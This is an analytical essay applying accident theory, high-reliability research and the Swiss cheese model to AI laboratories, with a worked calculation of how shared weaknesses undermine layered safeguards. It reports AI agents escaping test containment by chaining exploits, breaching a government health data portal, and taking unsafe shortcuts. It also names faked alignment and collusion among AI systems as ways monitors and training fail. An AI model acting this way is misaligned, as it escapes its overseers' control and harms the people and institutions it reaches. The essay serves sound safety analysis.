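In the overview, Hendrycks and colleagues adopt Perrow's idea that organizations cannot prevent every accident. They conclude that organizations should focus on keeping accidents from cascading into catastrophes.

Perrow's later work supports this distinction. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that had the same catastrophic potential. None caused a comparable disaster, because a catastrophe also requires conditions such as the wrong wind and an unwarned population nearby. Three Mile Island also supports the distinction, since the containment building worked even though the operators had misunderstood the accident for hours. An AI developer might get similar protection by testing a model on computers with no outside connection.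 Containment may be harder for AI than for gas, though, because people can keep copying a leaked model indefinitely, while a gas cloud eventually disperses.

The overview's argument that AI accidents are inevitable is looser than Perrow's. Its summary of his theory covers complexity but leaves out tight coupling, which the textbook adds. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that nobody fully understands deep learning systems and that they are less reliable than parts such as gas tanks. Perrow does associate limited understanding with complexity. Unreliable parts also make small failures more likely to coincide, but they mostly cause ordinary component-failure accidents. The overview adds that experts often fail to foresee new technologies and that it took years to discover the harm from lead in paint and gasoline. These are reasons to expect surprises, but they don't involve failures interacting.

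The overview opens its discussion of organizational risks with its best-known disasters, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the explosion at Chernobyl. These do not help to show that accidents are inevitable either. Perrow wrote that neither was truly a system accident, because designers, managers and workers had made large mistakes and both disasters were "clearly avoidable".

In the textbook, Hendrycks accurately states Perrow's conclusion that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems, however well people manage them. But he also lists organizational culture among the factors that the theory emphasizes. The political scientist Scott Sagan, who studied near misses with American nuclear weapons, had already extended the theory in this direction by adding the competing interests of groups within organizations, and Perrow welcomed the addition. Hopkins objects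 that such changes replace the theory instead of expanding it. His objection also applies to the textbook, because if culture has a large effect on accidents, a better culture could prevent many of them. That view is reasonable and probably more useful to a company, but Perrow developed the theory to explain accidents that good management could not prevent.

The biggest change is in the remedy. Perrow wanted society to abandon some systems with great catastrophic potential and shrink or redesign others. In 1981 he pointed out that nuclear plants supplied about 12% of American electricity, while other power stations had more than twice that in spare capacity. In a later retrospective, *Normal Accidents* in The Montreal Review, he wrote that if a system has both properties and the potential for catastrophe, "perhaps it should not exist".

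Hendrycks does not repeat this conclusion when he presents the theory. He recommends reducing complexity or coupling where possible, for example with color-coded wires and electrical connectors that fit together only one way. These prevent wiring mistakes, which are component failures. Perrow's suggestions change how the larger parts of a system affect one another. He saw no engineering need to store spent nuclear fuel on top of a reactor, where an accident in one could set off the other. A comparable measure for AI might be to prevent an agent that schedules a power grid's maintenance from also operating its switches. The textbook comes closest to Perrow when it warns that backup systems can add complexity, since few other theories of AI risk would give a reason to remove a safeguard.

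### The flipped reward sign

The overview includes only one accident from inside an AI laboratory, an OpenAI training run in which a reversed reward led the model to produce offensive text. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), by Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, gives the original account.

The researchers were training a language model with human ratings. They rewarded it for text that people would like and penalized it for straying too far from ordinary language. Then a bug reversed the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but Ziegler and colleagues report that the bug also reversed the penalty, so the text stayed fluent. The researchers had told raters to give very low marks to sexually explicit text. Because the model was now rewarded for text that would get low marks, it soon wrote nothing but sexually explicit text. The researchers were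 asleep and found the problem after the run had finished.

This case has some interactive complexity. One bug affected two parts of the training process, and an instruction meant to discourage explicit text encouraged it instead. Probably nobody would have predicted that combination from the instruction or the code alone.

The accident did not involve tight coupling, however. The run went on for hours, and anyone with the authority to stop it could have done so without damaging anything. No other system depended on the model, so the failure could not spread. Once someone looked, the cause was soon clear. Ziegler and colleagues suggested borrowing Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any assembly-line worker stop production, so that any rater could halt a bad training run. This is the kind of decentralized authority that Perrow thought complex systems need. Giving it to raters would have been easy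 because stopping the run would have done little harm.

On balance, this was a simple bug with nobody watching, which fits Hopkins's explanation better than Perrow's. A more recent incident did spread beyond the laboratory. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's report on a July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Agents under evaluation escaped their containment by chaining several exploits, and compromised live infrastructure outside OpenAI. But the failure seems to have spread through the agents' own hacking, so the incident is at least as much a case of rogue AI as of a normal accident.

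### Other applications to AI

Researchers applied Perrow's theory to AI before CAIS did. Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, argued that many AI systems might be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear plants are, because the systems are opaque and act faster than people can intervene. Maas also noted that operators may not recognize an AI system's near misses, and so may get few chances to learn before a serious failure.

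Maas allowed for exceptions, such as an algorithm that advises judges on sentencing. It may be badly biased, but courts act slowly enough for people to check its advice. Maas saw the greatest danger in competitive settings such as battlefields, where rival systems could escalate a conflict before anyone understood why. Maas advised regulators to look for ways to reduce coupling or opacity, to limit a system's speed and autonomy outside its intended setting, and to encourage varied designs so that one flaw would not affect every system at once. These proposals are closer to Perrow's emphasis on redesign than most of the textbook's advice on the subject is.

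Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, tried to turn the grid into a practical rating system. An assessor rates the coupling around an AI component as low, medium or high, and its interactions as linear, moderate or complex. The resulting risk of a system accident ranges from low, for low coupling with linear interactions, to catastrophic, for high coupling with complex interactions. A Roomba robot vacuum gets a medium rating for its movement around a home, because small changes in a room can alter its path in ways the owner doesn't understand.

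Williams and Yampolskiy admit that coupling can be "difficult and nebulous" to classify and that judgments of complexity are subjective, since a process that baffles a beginner may seem simple to an expert. Their Roomba example also shows how easily an assessor can miss an interaction. They estimated that the robot's movement could cause at most a few hundred dollars of damage, mostly from broken furniture or a fall down the stairs. They later added a note that a similar robot had become tangled in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, whom paramedics had to free.

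For any rating of medium or above, the Center for AI Safety recommends reducing complexity and adding centralized control. Perrow would probably have agreed about reducing complexity but not about centralizing control. Central control helps people respond quickly in a tightly coupled system, but it can take decisions away from the operators best placed to understand an unusual failure.

Recent work looks at AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps and often use other software. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes how one agent's small mistake can grow as it passes down a chain of agents, because each typically accepts the previous one's output without checking it. This cascade is linear, so people can trace the mistake from one agent to the next, and a check between two of them might stop it. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025)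 warns of "strong coupling", meaning agents so similar and trusting that they copy one another's bad behavior. Errors can spread that way even when there is plenty of time to intervene, so strong coupling is not quite the same as Perrow's tight coupling.

The closest experimental parallel is *Agent Meltdowns* (2026), which studies how agents respond to harmless errors in the software around them. Agents built on models of different sizes and from different companies sometimes did something unsafe in response, even though nobody was attacking or misleading them. The study proposes training agents to stop gracefully when they cannot finish a task, because otherwise they may look for unsafe shortcuts in an effort to be helpful. Like the operators at Three Mile Island, the agents made a small fault worse by doing roughly what they had been trained to do. The study leaves experiments with several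 compounding errors to future work, so it does not yet show the interacting failures that Perrow described.

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), anyone who applies Perrow's theory to a particular AI deployment needs to explain which failures could combine, how they would affect one another, and why nobody could intervene in time. It isn't enough to observe that the model is complicated.

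Perrow became more cautious about such connections after 2000, when many people had expected old date formats to crash computers around the world. There were many failures, but they stayed isolated, partly because companies had spent years on repairs and people were watching for trouble. Perrow concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought, and that his theory suited single systems, such as a plant or an airplane, better than the looser connections between them. If automated agents come to make decisions throughout society, as Hendrycks thinks they might, some of those connections could become much tighter.

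## High-reliability organizations, safety culture and Chernobyl

Perrow concluded that organizations running complex, tightly coupled technology would eventually have a serious accident, however good their managers were. In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, looked for organizations that seemed bound to fail but had not, and tried to find out why.

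### The Berkeley studies

The team studied the US Navy's aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system, and the California utility PG&E, including its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, recalls that formal interviews and questionnaires were of little use because they require researchers to already know roughly what goes on. The team did intensive case studies instead. For the carriers, the researchers went to sea and followed two ships, under four captains, through training and across the Pacific.

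*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes aircraft carriers, which looked like poor candidates for reliability because their crews were young and turned over almost completely every forty months or so, while half the officers left each year. The researchers came to think that the turnover helped. Because newcomers kept arriving, training never stopped, and young officers questioned habits that a settled crew might no longer have noticed. When the Navy cut one ship's preparation by two weeks to save money, the risks to its crew and equipment rose visibly.

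The Navy has a steep hierarchy, but events on the flight deck moved too fast for decisions to go up the chain of command. Even the lowest-ranked sailor who saw a danger had a duty to suspend flight operations without asking a superior, and faced no penalty for being wrong.

Crews also checked one another constantly. Four engines control the cables that stop a landing aircraft, and sailors set each engine by hand for the aircraft's weight and speed. A setting that is too heavy can pull out the tailhook, and one that is too light can let the aircraft roll off the deck into the sea. As many as a dozen people around the ship might listen as crews called out the settings. By April 1987, aircraft had made 250,000 of these landings on the carrier Enterprise, which required about a million settings, and no aircraft had been lost to a recorded setting error. For the whole fleet, Rochlin and colleagues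 estimated about one uncorrected error with serious consequences per million settings, which is six nines (99.9999%) of reliability.

That estimate leaves out wrong settings that a sailor corrected in time, because the Navy did not record them. The study therefore cannot show how many errors the checks stopped.

A larger gap in the evidence is that, as Roberts acknowledges, most research in this field begins by choosing organizations that seem reliable. Without a comparison group that failed, it is hard to tell which habits prevent accidents. She repeats an apocryphal story about an artillery crew in which one soldier stood to the side with his fist clenched whenever the gun fired. Nobody knew why until a veteran of the First World War explained that the soldier in that position used to hold the horses.

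The team also studied parts of organizations rather than whole ones. PG&E ran the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, but it also ran the gas pipeline that exploded in San Bruno, California, in 2010. Roberts lists that explosion among recent failures of reliability. An AI company could similarly have a careful security team and a careless product team.

High-reliability theory implies that two companies with the same technology can face very different odds of disaster, which is the kind of prediction a distinct theory of catastrophe would need to make. The Berkeley studies make this prediction plausible, but they were not designed to test it.

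### Five features of reliable organizations

In 1999 Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld condensed the research on high-reliability organizations into five features. They called the result collective mindfulness. The Field Guide's *Organizing for High Reliability*, a summary of their paper, credits them with shifting attention from the structure of reliable organizations to what people in them do. Weick and Sutcliffe later presented the features to managers in the book *Managing the Unexpected*.

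| Feature | In a high-reliability organization | What it would require of an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | People report and study mistakes and near misses, and treat a quiet period as a reason to look harder | Investigate strange behavior in tests even when it did no harm |
| Reluctance to simplify | People with different expertise offer competing explanations of an event | Have outsiders challenge the verdict that an odd result was only a bug |
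| Sensitivity to operations | A small group always knows what the system is doing | Keep someone on watch during training runs, including overnight |
| Commitment to resilience | Teams practice improvising when something unexpected happens | Rehearse the theft of a model or an agent's escape from a test |
| Deference to expertise | Decisions go to whoever knows most, and anyone can halt operations | Let any engineer pause a run, and let security staff delay a launch |

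The textbook's reference list attributes these features to a 2017 article by the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, and the overview cites his short 2018 note. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) draws three lessons from the research. First, AI systems should help people and machines work together as a high-reliability organization, for instance by monitoring for anomalies and referring problems to the right human expert. Second, they should monitor the human team and halt operations if its members become complacent or stubborn. Third, nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organization cannot achieve high reliability.

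Dietterich illustrated the last lesson with face recognition. Police in South Wales used it at 15 public events and found 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants, but they also got 2,451 false alarms. A police force could handle that many errors if its staff checked every alarm. But an officer confronting an armed suspect could not check an alarm from a body camera, and Dietterich could not imagine an organization that would make face recognition safe in that situation.

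In the textbook, Hendrycks repeats the advice about designing AI systems almost point for point. His discussion of high-reliability organizations leaves out the advice against deployment, just as his discussion of normal accidents leaves out Perrow's view that some technologies should not exist. He also leaves out the idea of an AI that can overrule a stubborn human team, probably wisely, since the book is about losing control of AI. Much of what remains concerns how AI could help organizations in general, for example by inventing surprising situations for a team to practice on. The textbook gives less guidance on how a company should run its own laboratory.

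Other papers have borrowed similar ideas. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) recommended learning from institutions with strong safety records in hazardous industries. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) drew on the five features for managing AI agents. Agents don't worry about annoying their bosses, which should make reporting easier. But agents built on one model may share blind spots, so a team of them could struggle to produce the competing explanations the theory calls for. Dietterich recommended combining different models partly for this reason.

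### Safety culture and Chernobyl

In the overview, Hendrycks and colleagues call safety culture one of the most important human factors in preventing catastrophes. The term spread after the 1986 disaster at Chernobyl, a nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, used it that year in its first report on the accident. The panel's 1991 report *Safety Culture* defined it as the characteristics and attitudes of organizations and individuals that make nuclear safety an overriding priority.

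One part of safety culture is a questioning attitude. Before starting a task, workers should ask whether they understand it, whether anything is unusual, and what could go wrong. The overview's definition follows a 2011 policy statement in which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked people to keep challenging existing conditions to find discrepancies that might lead to an error.

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded during a safety test. Engineers wanted to know whether a turbine slowing down after a power cut could keep the cooling pumps running until backup generators started. The regional grid needed electricity, so its controller delayed the test by about nine hours, and a night shift that had not prepared for it took over. The reactor's power then fell far below the planned level. The operators pulled out control rods to recover some of it and went ahead at less than a third of the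 intended minimum. Less than a minute into the test, someone pressed the emergency shutdown button, and the power surged.

The reactor's design made this possible. When water in the core turned to steam, the reaction sped up, which made the reactor unstable at low power. The control rods also had graphite sections at their lower ends. When the rods entered from their highest position, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core and briefly strengthened the reaction there. Inserting the rods with the shutdown button may therefore have triggered the final surge.

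In 1986 INSAG relied on the Soviet account and mainly blamed the operators. Its 1992 revision, INSAG-7, shifted the emphasis to the reactor's design. Some of the operators' supposed violations had not broken the rules at the time. Engineers had seen the problem with the rods in 1983, during tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The designers told other plants about it and promised changes, but had not made them by the time of the accident. INSAG still considered the operators' actions ill-judged, but it found a poor safety culture throughout the Soviet nuclear industry, including among the designers and regulators.

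The overview's account mixes the two versions. Hendrycks and colleagues first describe a test "mishandled by an inadequately prepared night shift crew", which is close to the 1986 report. Later they mention the design flaws and suggest that a questioning attitude during the test might have prevented the explosion. That may be right, since the operators could have abandoned the test when the power fell. But they apparently did not know the danger the control rods posed. The designers knew about it and had three years to ask whether the reactor should keep running in that condition. An AI company applying this lesson would worry less about how alert the engineers on duty are and more about who decides whether to fix a known flaw before the next release.

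In the overview's general description of safety culture, Hendrycks and colleagues write that people in a strong safety culture treat safety as a key objective rather than a constraint. The carriers don't fit this description. According to Rochlin and colleagues, safety and reliability there were "fixed boundary conditions", and crews spent their time improving capability within them. Such conditions are constraints, and they may protect people better than an objective would, because managers can trade one objective against another.

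Hendrycks and colleagues also repeat a claim by Bruce Blair, a former nuclear launch officer, that the US Air Force once set its missile unlock codes to eight zeros. The claim is at least disputed, since the article they cite for it is headlined *Air Force Swears: Our Nuke Launch Code Was Never '00000000'*.

### What the overview recommends

Hendrycks and colleagues end their section on organizational risks with ten recommendations for AI developers:

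- Hire outside red teams to look for hazards before a model's release.
- Provide positive evidence of safety before training or deploying a model.
- Release models in stages, and wait until current systems have proved safe before deploying stronger ones.
- Review research for dangerous uses before publishing it, and do not open-source the most powerful systems.
- Prepare plans for responding to security and safety incidents.
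- Appoint a chief risk officer, and an internal audit team that reports to the board.
- Have the risk officer review major decisions, and make clear who is responsible for them.
- Follow safe design principles such as redundancy, loose coupling and separation of duties.
- Build information security that may eventually need to match that of the best government agencies.
- Assign a large share of research scientists to safety, such as 30% or more.

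Most of this is sensible, but little of it comes from the Berkeley studies. Hendrycks and colleagues connect only the response plans to high-reliability organizations, and they take the risk officer and the auditors from industries such as finance and medicine. They leave out the carriers' most striking rule, which would give an ordinary engineer the authority to stop a training run, even though the overview's main example of an AI accident is a run that nobody stopped. The list also doesn't include collecting reports of near misses, a practice that the overview praises a few pages earlier.

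The overview's story of the overruled chief risk officer, titled "Weak Safety Culture", shows why such reports matter. After the company releases its first model, a hacker uses it in a failed attack on a large bank. The executives block the model from giving that kind of help, decide that things turned out fine, and release a stronger model, which terrorists later exploit. The risk officer resigns but has signed an agreement not to criticize the company, so the public never hears the warnings.

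The hacker had little experience but had got further than anyone before. The executives counted the attack as a success, whereas a company preoccupied with failure would have treated it as a near disaster.

### Sagan's near misses

The dispute between Perrow and the Berkeley researchers has the same ambiguity. Sagan tried to settle it in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by studying American nuclear forces, and he found a long list of near misses. The forces had looked like an excellent example of a high-reliability organization because they had never set off a nuclear weapon by accident.

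In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and raised the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots of nuclear-armed interceptors prepared to take off, believing that a war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

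In 1968 a B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland, close to an early-warning radar it had been helping to monitor. Sagan pointed out that if a bomb had exploded and destroyed the radar, US commanders might have mistaken the loss of the radar for the start of a Soviet attack. In both cases a safety measure created part of the danger, as Perrow would have expected. Sagan concluded that the record fitted Perrow's theory better.

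Leveson, Dulac and colleagues observe in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009) that Sagan's cases could show either how lucky the country was or how well defended the system was. Hendrycks makes the same point in the textbook and leaves the question open. For example, Perrow's supporters can call the arrival of the officer at Volk Field luck, while the Berkeley researchers can call it the skilled improvisation they had seen at sea.

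A run of near misses without a disaster does not settle how fragile an organization is. Suppose it has had 20 near misses and no disaster. If each had a 1% chance of ending in disaster, the chance of avoiding disaster in all 20 was about 82%. If each had a 10% chance, it was about 12%. The record is therefore only about seven times as likely under the 1% estimate as under the 10% estimate, and someone with strong reasons to think the organization was fragile could reasonably keep thinking so.

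It seems more useful to look at what kept each near miss from becoming an accident, and whether it would work again. If a barrier built for the purpose stops an AI agent from leaving its test environment, that is some evidence that the defenses work. If the agent gets through the barrier and stops only because its task has ended, the company avoided an accident by luck.

### Do AI developers meet the conditions?

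Hendrycks, citing Leveson and colleagues, lists four reservations about high-reliability theory. Each concerns a condition that the studied organizations had and others may lack.

The first condition is a well-understood and stable technology. La Porte wrote in 1991 that people in these organizations knew almost everything technical about their work. Leveson and colleagues add that aircraft carriers had gone through only a few major changes in nearly 75 years. In the researchers' earlier description, however, no one on a carrier knew every task, and crews after the Second World War learned to handle jets at sea without books to guide them. Even so, somebody understood how each piece of equipment worked, while no leading AI developer has that understanding of its models. The companies also replace their models so often that the lessons of one may be out of date by the time anyone has learned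 them.

Safety was also nearly the whole mission. Air traffic control exists to keep aircraft apart, and in peacetime a carrier can cancel flights in bad weather without major consequences. Leveson and colleagues note that a carrier would have other priorities in a war. OpenAI and Anthropic both describe safe AI as central to their missions, but they also compete to sell AI, so a long delay is expensive. This makes them more like a chemical company, which has to make its product without harming people nearby. Official statements are also weak evidence of priorities. Before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, NASA managers said that safety came first, but the agency gave shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down the seconds to a construction deadline.

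AI developers could more easily meet the condition of loose coupling. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft miles apart and divide the sky into sectors, so there is usually time to correct a mistake. This makes air traffic control a poor counterexample to Perrow, who predicted trouble only in tightly coupled systems. But engineers created that slack on purpose, which is encouraging for AI developers. A company could create similar slack by waiting weeks to release a finished model, or by limiting what its agents can change without approval.

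Hendrycks also cautions that people on the front line may not know enough about the whole system to make good decisions. Leveson and colleagues point out that low-ranking sailors only have the authority to abort a landing, which is almost always safe at sea. At a busy airport, pilots who abandoned a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from another runway. Chernobyl is the extreme case, because pressing the emergency button may have made things worse.

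AI developers mostly meet this condition during training, when stopping a run delays work and costs money but endangers nobody. Once a hospital or a power company depends on a model, suddenly switching it off could be dangerous, so the developer would need to prepare a safe way to stop it. The LessWrong essay *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* adds that the people who know most about designing AI may not be the ones who think most carefully about security, so it is not obvious whose expertise should prevail.

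Hospitals offer the best-known test of whether the five features work elsewhere. The essay describes a report in which one hospital's serious safety events fell to zero over nine years after a set of organizational changes. The hospital's own risk department reviewed the reports, and the essay describes the result as hard to believe. *Safety III* (2026) says that healthcare as a whole has made relatively limited progress in reducing preventable harm since 1999, apart from a few targeted areas. Hospitals have an advantage over AI laboratories because they repeat similar procedures and often find out quickly when something has gone wrong.

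### Incident reporting by AI companies

Outsiders cannot easily observe an AI company's culture, but they can see some of what it reports. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). A company preoccupied with failure would publish such cases. A competitor that published none would not necessarily have safer agents, since it might not be looking for problems or might be keeping them quiet. But the 19 cases do not give a failure rate, because outsiders don't know how many others there were or how many tasks the agents carried out.

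A clearer weakness is that the five features mainly describe how information moves inside an organization. Roberts herself thinks that researchers have paid too little attention to the links between organizations. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In Dietterich's summary, reliable organizations spread news of anomalies widely so that it reaches whoever can make sense of it, but in this case many of those people worked for a foreign government.

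California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, closes only part of this gap. It gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. Most of the incidents it covers involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already begun. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls and thereby materially raises the risk of catastrophe. A breach with minor effects would probably not have to be reported.

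American aviation has a broader system. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report near misses confidentially to NASA, which cannot punish them. A prompt report usually protects them from penalties for unintentional violations. A similar scheme for AI could collect errors that somebody caught in time, a kind of error the Navy never wrote down.

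## The Swiss cheese model and layered defenses

Most errors do no harm because something else stops them, such as a colleague, an alarm or an automatic shutoff. The psychologist James Reason spent much of his career studying why this protection sometimes fails. He became interested in error in the early 1970s, when he was making tea while his cat howled to be fed and he put a spoonful of cat food in the teapot. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces how that interest led to the Swiss cheese model, one of the most popular models in safety research.

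In 1987, while Reason was struggling with a book on human error, the nuclear engineer John Wreathall visited him and drew overlapping planes on a napkin in a pub to represent an organization's defenses. Reason added holes to them. The idea for the planes came from defense in depth, the nuclear industry's practice of using several different safeguards so that one can stop what another misses. Rob Lee, who ran Australia's air-safety investigations, later compared the planes to slices of Swiss cheese. Reason adopted the comparison in a simplified version of the model, which he published in a 2000 article for doctors, and that version became famous.

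### Active failures and latent conditions

Reason (2000), in *Human error*, describes defenses as slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually causes no harm. An accident happens when holes in many slices line up for a moment and let a hazard through.

Some holes come from active failures, which are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, such as a nurse who picks up the wrong drug. Their effects are usually brief. Other holes come from latent conditions, which designers, managers and writers of procedures create, sometimes through reasonable decisions, and which can lie dormant for years. Understaffing and time pressure make errors more likely, while an unreliable alarm weakens a defense directly. Reason compares active failures to mosquitoes, which keep coming even if people swat them one by one. He argues that it is better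 to drain the swamp they breed in, which represents the latent conditions.

At Chernobyl, the decision to continue the test at very low power was an active failure, while the known flaw in the control rods was a latent condition. Reason puts more weight on the operators' violations of procedure than the revised 1992 report on the accident does.

The distinction is useful because latent conditions are easier to find in advance. Before OpenAI's flipped-reward accident, anyone could have noticed that training runs continued overnight with nobody watching, even though nobody could have predicted which line of code would contain the bug. According to Larouzee and Le Coze, Reason also argued that people higher in an organization can create more of these conditions. For example, an executive who cuts the testing budget can weaken every training run for a year, rather than the single run a tired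 engineer might spoil.

### The CAIS version

In the overview, Hendrycks and colleagues use the Swiss cheese model as their main illustration of how technical measures can make an organization safer. Their slices, or layers of defense, are safety culture, red teaming, anomaly detection, information security and transparency. Each layer makes up for weaknesses in the others, so none has to be perfect.

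In the textbook, Hendrycks adds several defenses against emergent capabilities, abilities that appear unexpectedly as models grow. A developer could use three times the computing power of the previous training run, instead of ten times, so that fewer new abilities appear at once. It could then test the model for dangerous abilities, release it to a few users at first, and keep monitoring it as more people gain access.

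Both texts keep the slices and holes but drop most of Reason's explanation of where the holes come from. Hendrycks cites a 1990 paper by Reason on latent human failures as the source of the model, but never mentions latent failures when explaining it.

The omission matters most for safety culture, which CAIS presents as one of five slices. On Reason's account, a poor safety culture would be closer to a shared cause that can open holes in all the other slices. A company that takes safety lightly will probably give its red team too little time, ignore alerts about odd behavior and spend too little on security. Its defenses could then fail together even though they have almost nothing in common technically.

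Defense in depth is one of eight safe design principles in the textbook. These are the other seven:

- Redundancy: provide backups for critical parts, as a car has a handbrake as well as a foot brake.
- Separation of duties: divide control so that no single person or AI can misuse the whole system.
- Least privilege: give each person or AI only the access that its task requires.
- Fail-safes: make sure that a system does no harm when it stops working, like an elevator with automatic brakes.
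- Antifragility: build systems that become stronger after setbacks, as bones do after exercise.
- Negative feedback: add processes that counteract a dangerous change, such as disconnecting an AI that is gaining too much power.
- Transparency: help operators understand a system well enough to use it safely, as pilots understand an autopilot.

Hendrycks acknowledges that these principles can backfire. For example, an antifragile AI may need to keep learning while people use it. Microsoft's chatbot Tay did this on Twitter in 2016. It began posting racist and sexist remarks within hours, and Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours.

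Hendrycks also advises designers to include layers that limit the damage after an accident. The Titanic had watertight compartments to keep it afloat but too few lifeboats for everyone on board. The overview's five slices are similarly unbalanced. They mostly help a company prevent or notice a failure, and none would do much to contain a stolen model once copies were spreading.

### Three layers and a shared weakness

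Hendrycks suggests that each added layer can often remove about 90% of the remaining risk, which adds one nine of reliability. He gives three examples. Fine-tuning teaches a model to reject 90% of harmful requests. An "artificial conscience" keeps the AI from harming people in pursuit of its objective, but fails 10% of the time. AI watchdogs monitor the system and catch bad behavior nine times out of ten. If the three layers fail independently, the share of harmful events that gets past all of them is:

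0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

That is 0.1%, or three nines of reliability.

Now suppose that 1% of harmful events have some feature that defeats all three layers. Perhaps the developer built all three from the same model, which does not recognize a certain kind of harm. Each layer still misses 10% of events overall, so a test of any one layer would give the same result as before. Among the other 99% of events, each layer must miss about 9.09%, because (0.10 − 0.01) / 0.99 ≈ 0.0909. If the layers fail independently on those events, the total share that gets through is:

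0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0909³ ≈ 0.0107

About 1.07% of harmful events now get through, so the defenses have roughly two nines of reliability. The shared weakness affects only one event in a hundred, but it makes failure almost eleven times as common.

A fourth layer with the same weakness would only reduce the figure from 1.07% to 1.01%, and no number of such layers could bring it below 1%. But an unrelated fourth layer that stopped only half of all events would reduce it to about 0.54%. Adding a mediocre safeguard can therefore reduce risk more than adding a good one, if the mediocre one fails for different reasons than the existing layers.

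A developer could look for shared weaknesses by testing the layers together. If the layers were independent, 1% of harmful events would get past the first two, but in this example about 1.8% do. The third layer stops only about 41% of the events that get past the first two, although it would stop 90% of all harmful events on its own. A combined test would reveal the problem only if it included events with the troublesome feature, and the testers may not have thought of them.

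The example also assumes that all three layers apply to every harmful event. Fine-tuning can block someone who asks for help with a biological weapon. But an AI that does harm in pursuit of its own objective may never receive a harmful request, so only the conscience and the watchdogs could stop it. Even if those two layers were fully independent, 1% of such events would get through.

### Do AI safeguards share weaknesses?

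AI developers increasingly rely on layered defenses. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, contrast this approach with the older hope of finding a single solution to alignment. They note that Google DeepMind invokes defense in depth against misuse and that OpenAI lists it as a core principle. They also quote the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which found that no current method could reliably prevent "even overtly unsafe outputs". If every layer is unreliable, safety depends heavily on whether the layers fail at different times.

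In an example from Dung and Mai, ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent. If they always failed in the same cases, the ten together would fail 10% of the time, which is worse than a single technique with a 1% failure rate.

To find out how much real techniques overlap, they examined seven. Three train a model on someone else's judgments. Human feedback uses judgments from a group of people, AI feedback uses those of another AI applying written rules, and weak-to-strong generalization uses those of a supervisor less capable than the model. In debate, two AIs argue before a human judge. In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs, then uses the results to train stronger AIs. Representation engineering finds patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such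 as honesty, and changes them. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own.

Dung and Mai then considered seven conditions under which these techniques might fail. Their judgments, apart from three cases they consider unclear, are as follows:

| Condition | Techniques that might fail |
|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling or unable to bear the cost of safety | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI |
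| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behavior | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave widely | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
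| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Models generalize from safety training in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI |

AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization have the same six weaknesses, and human feedback has five of them. These three techniques are also the easiest to add to companies' existing training methods. A developer that used all three might appear to have three layers of defense but get little extra protection against a model that fakes good behavior.

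Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, because dangerous generalization is the only weakness they clearly share. Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them, although they knew of no leading model trained through debate.

They acknowledge that the analysis is exploratory, and it relies mostly on argument. Some of the judgments are inconsistent. For iterated amplification, they rule out deception and collusion in their table but write in the text that both could occur. The table also lists the conditions that might defeat a technique, but not how often they would. Two techniques that are both vulnerable to deception could still fail on different occasions, so the overlap does not establish whether the shared weakness in the earlier calculation should be 1%, 10% or almost nothing.

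Dung and Mai set aside monitoring, safety evaluations and governance, but they consider these promising additions because they differ so much from training techniques. This gives some support to the CAIS layers, which are mostly measures of this kind. A red team and a locked server room are unlikely to have the same technical flaw, and their main shared weakness is probably that they depend on the same company for funding.

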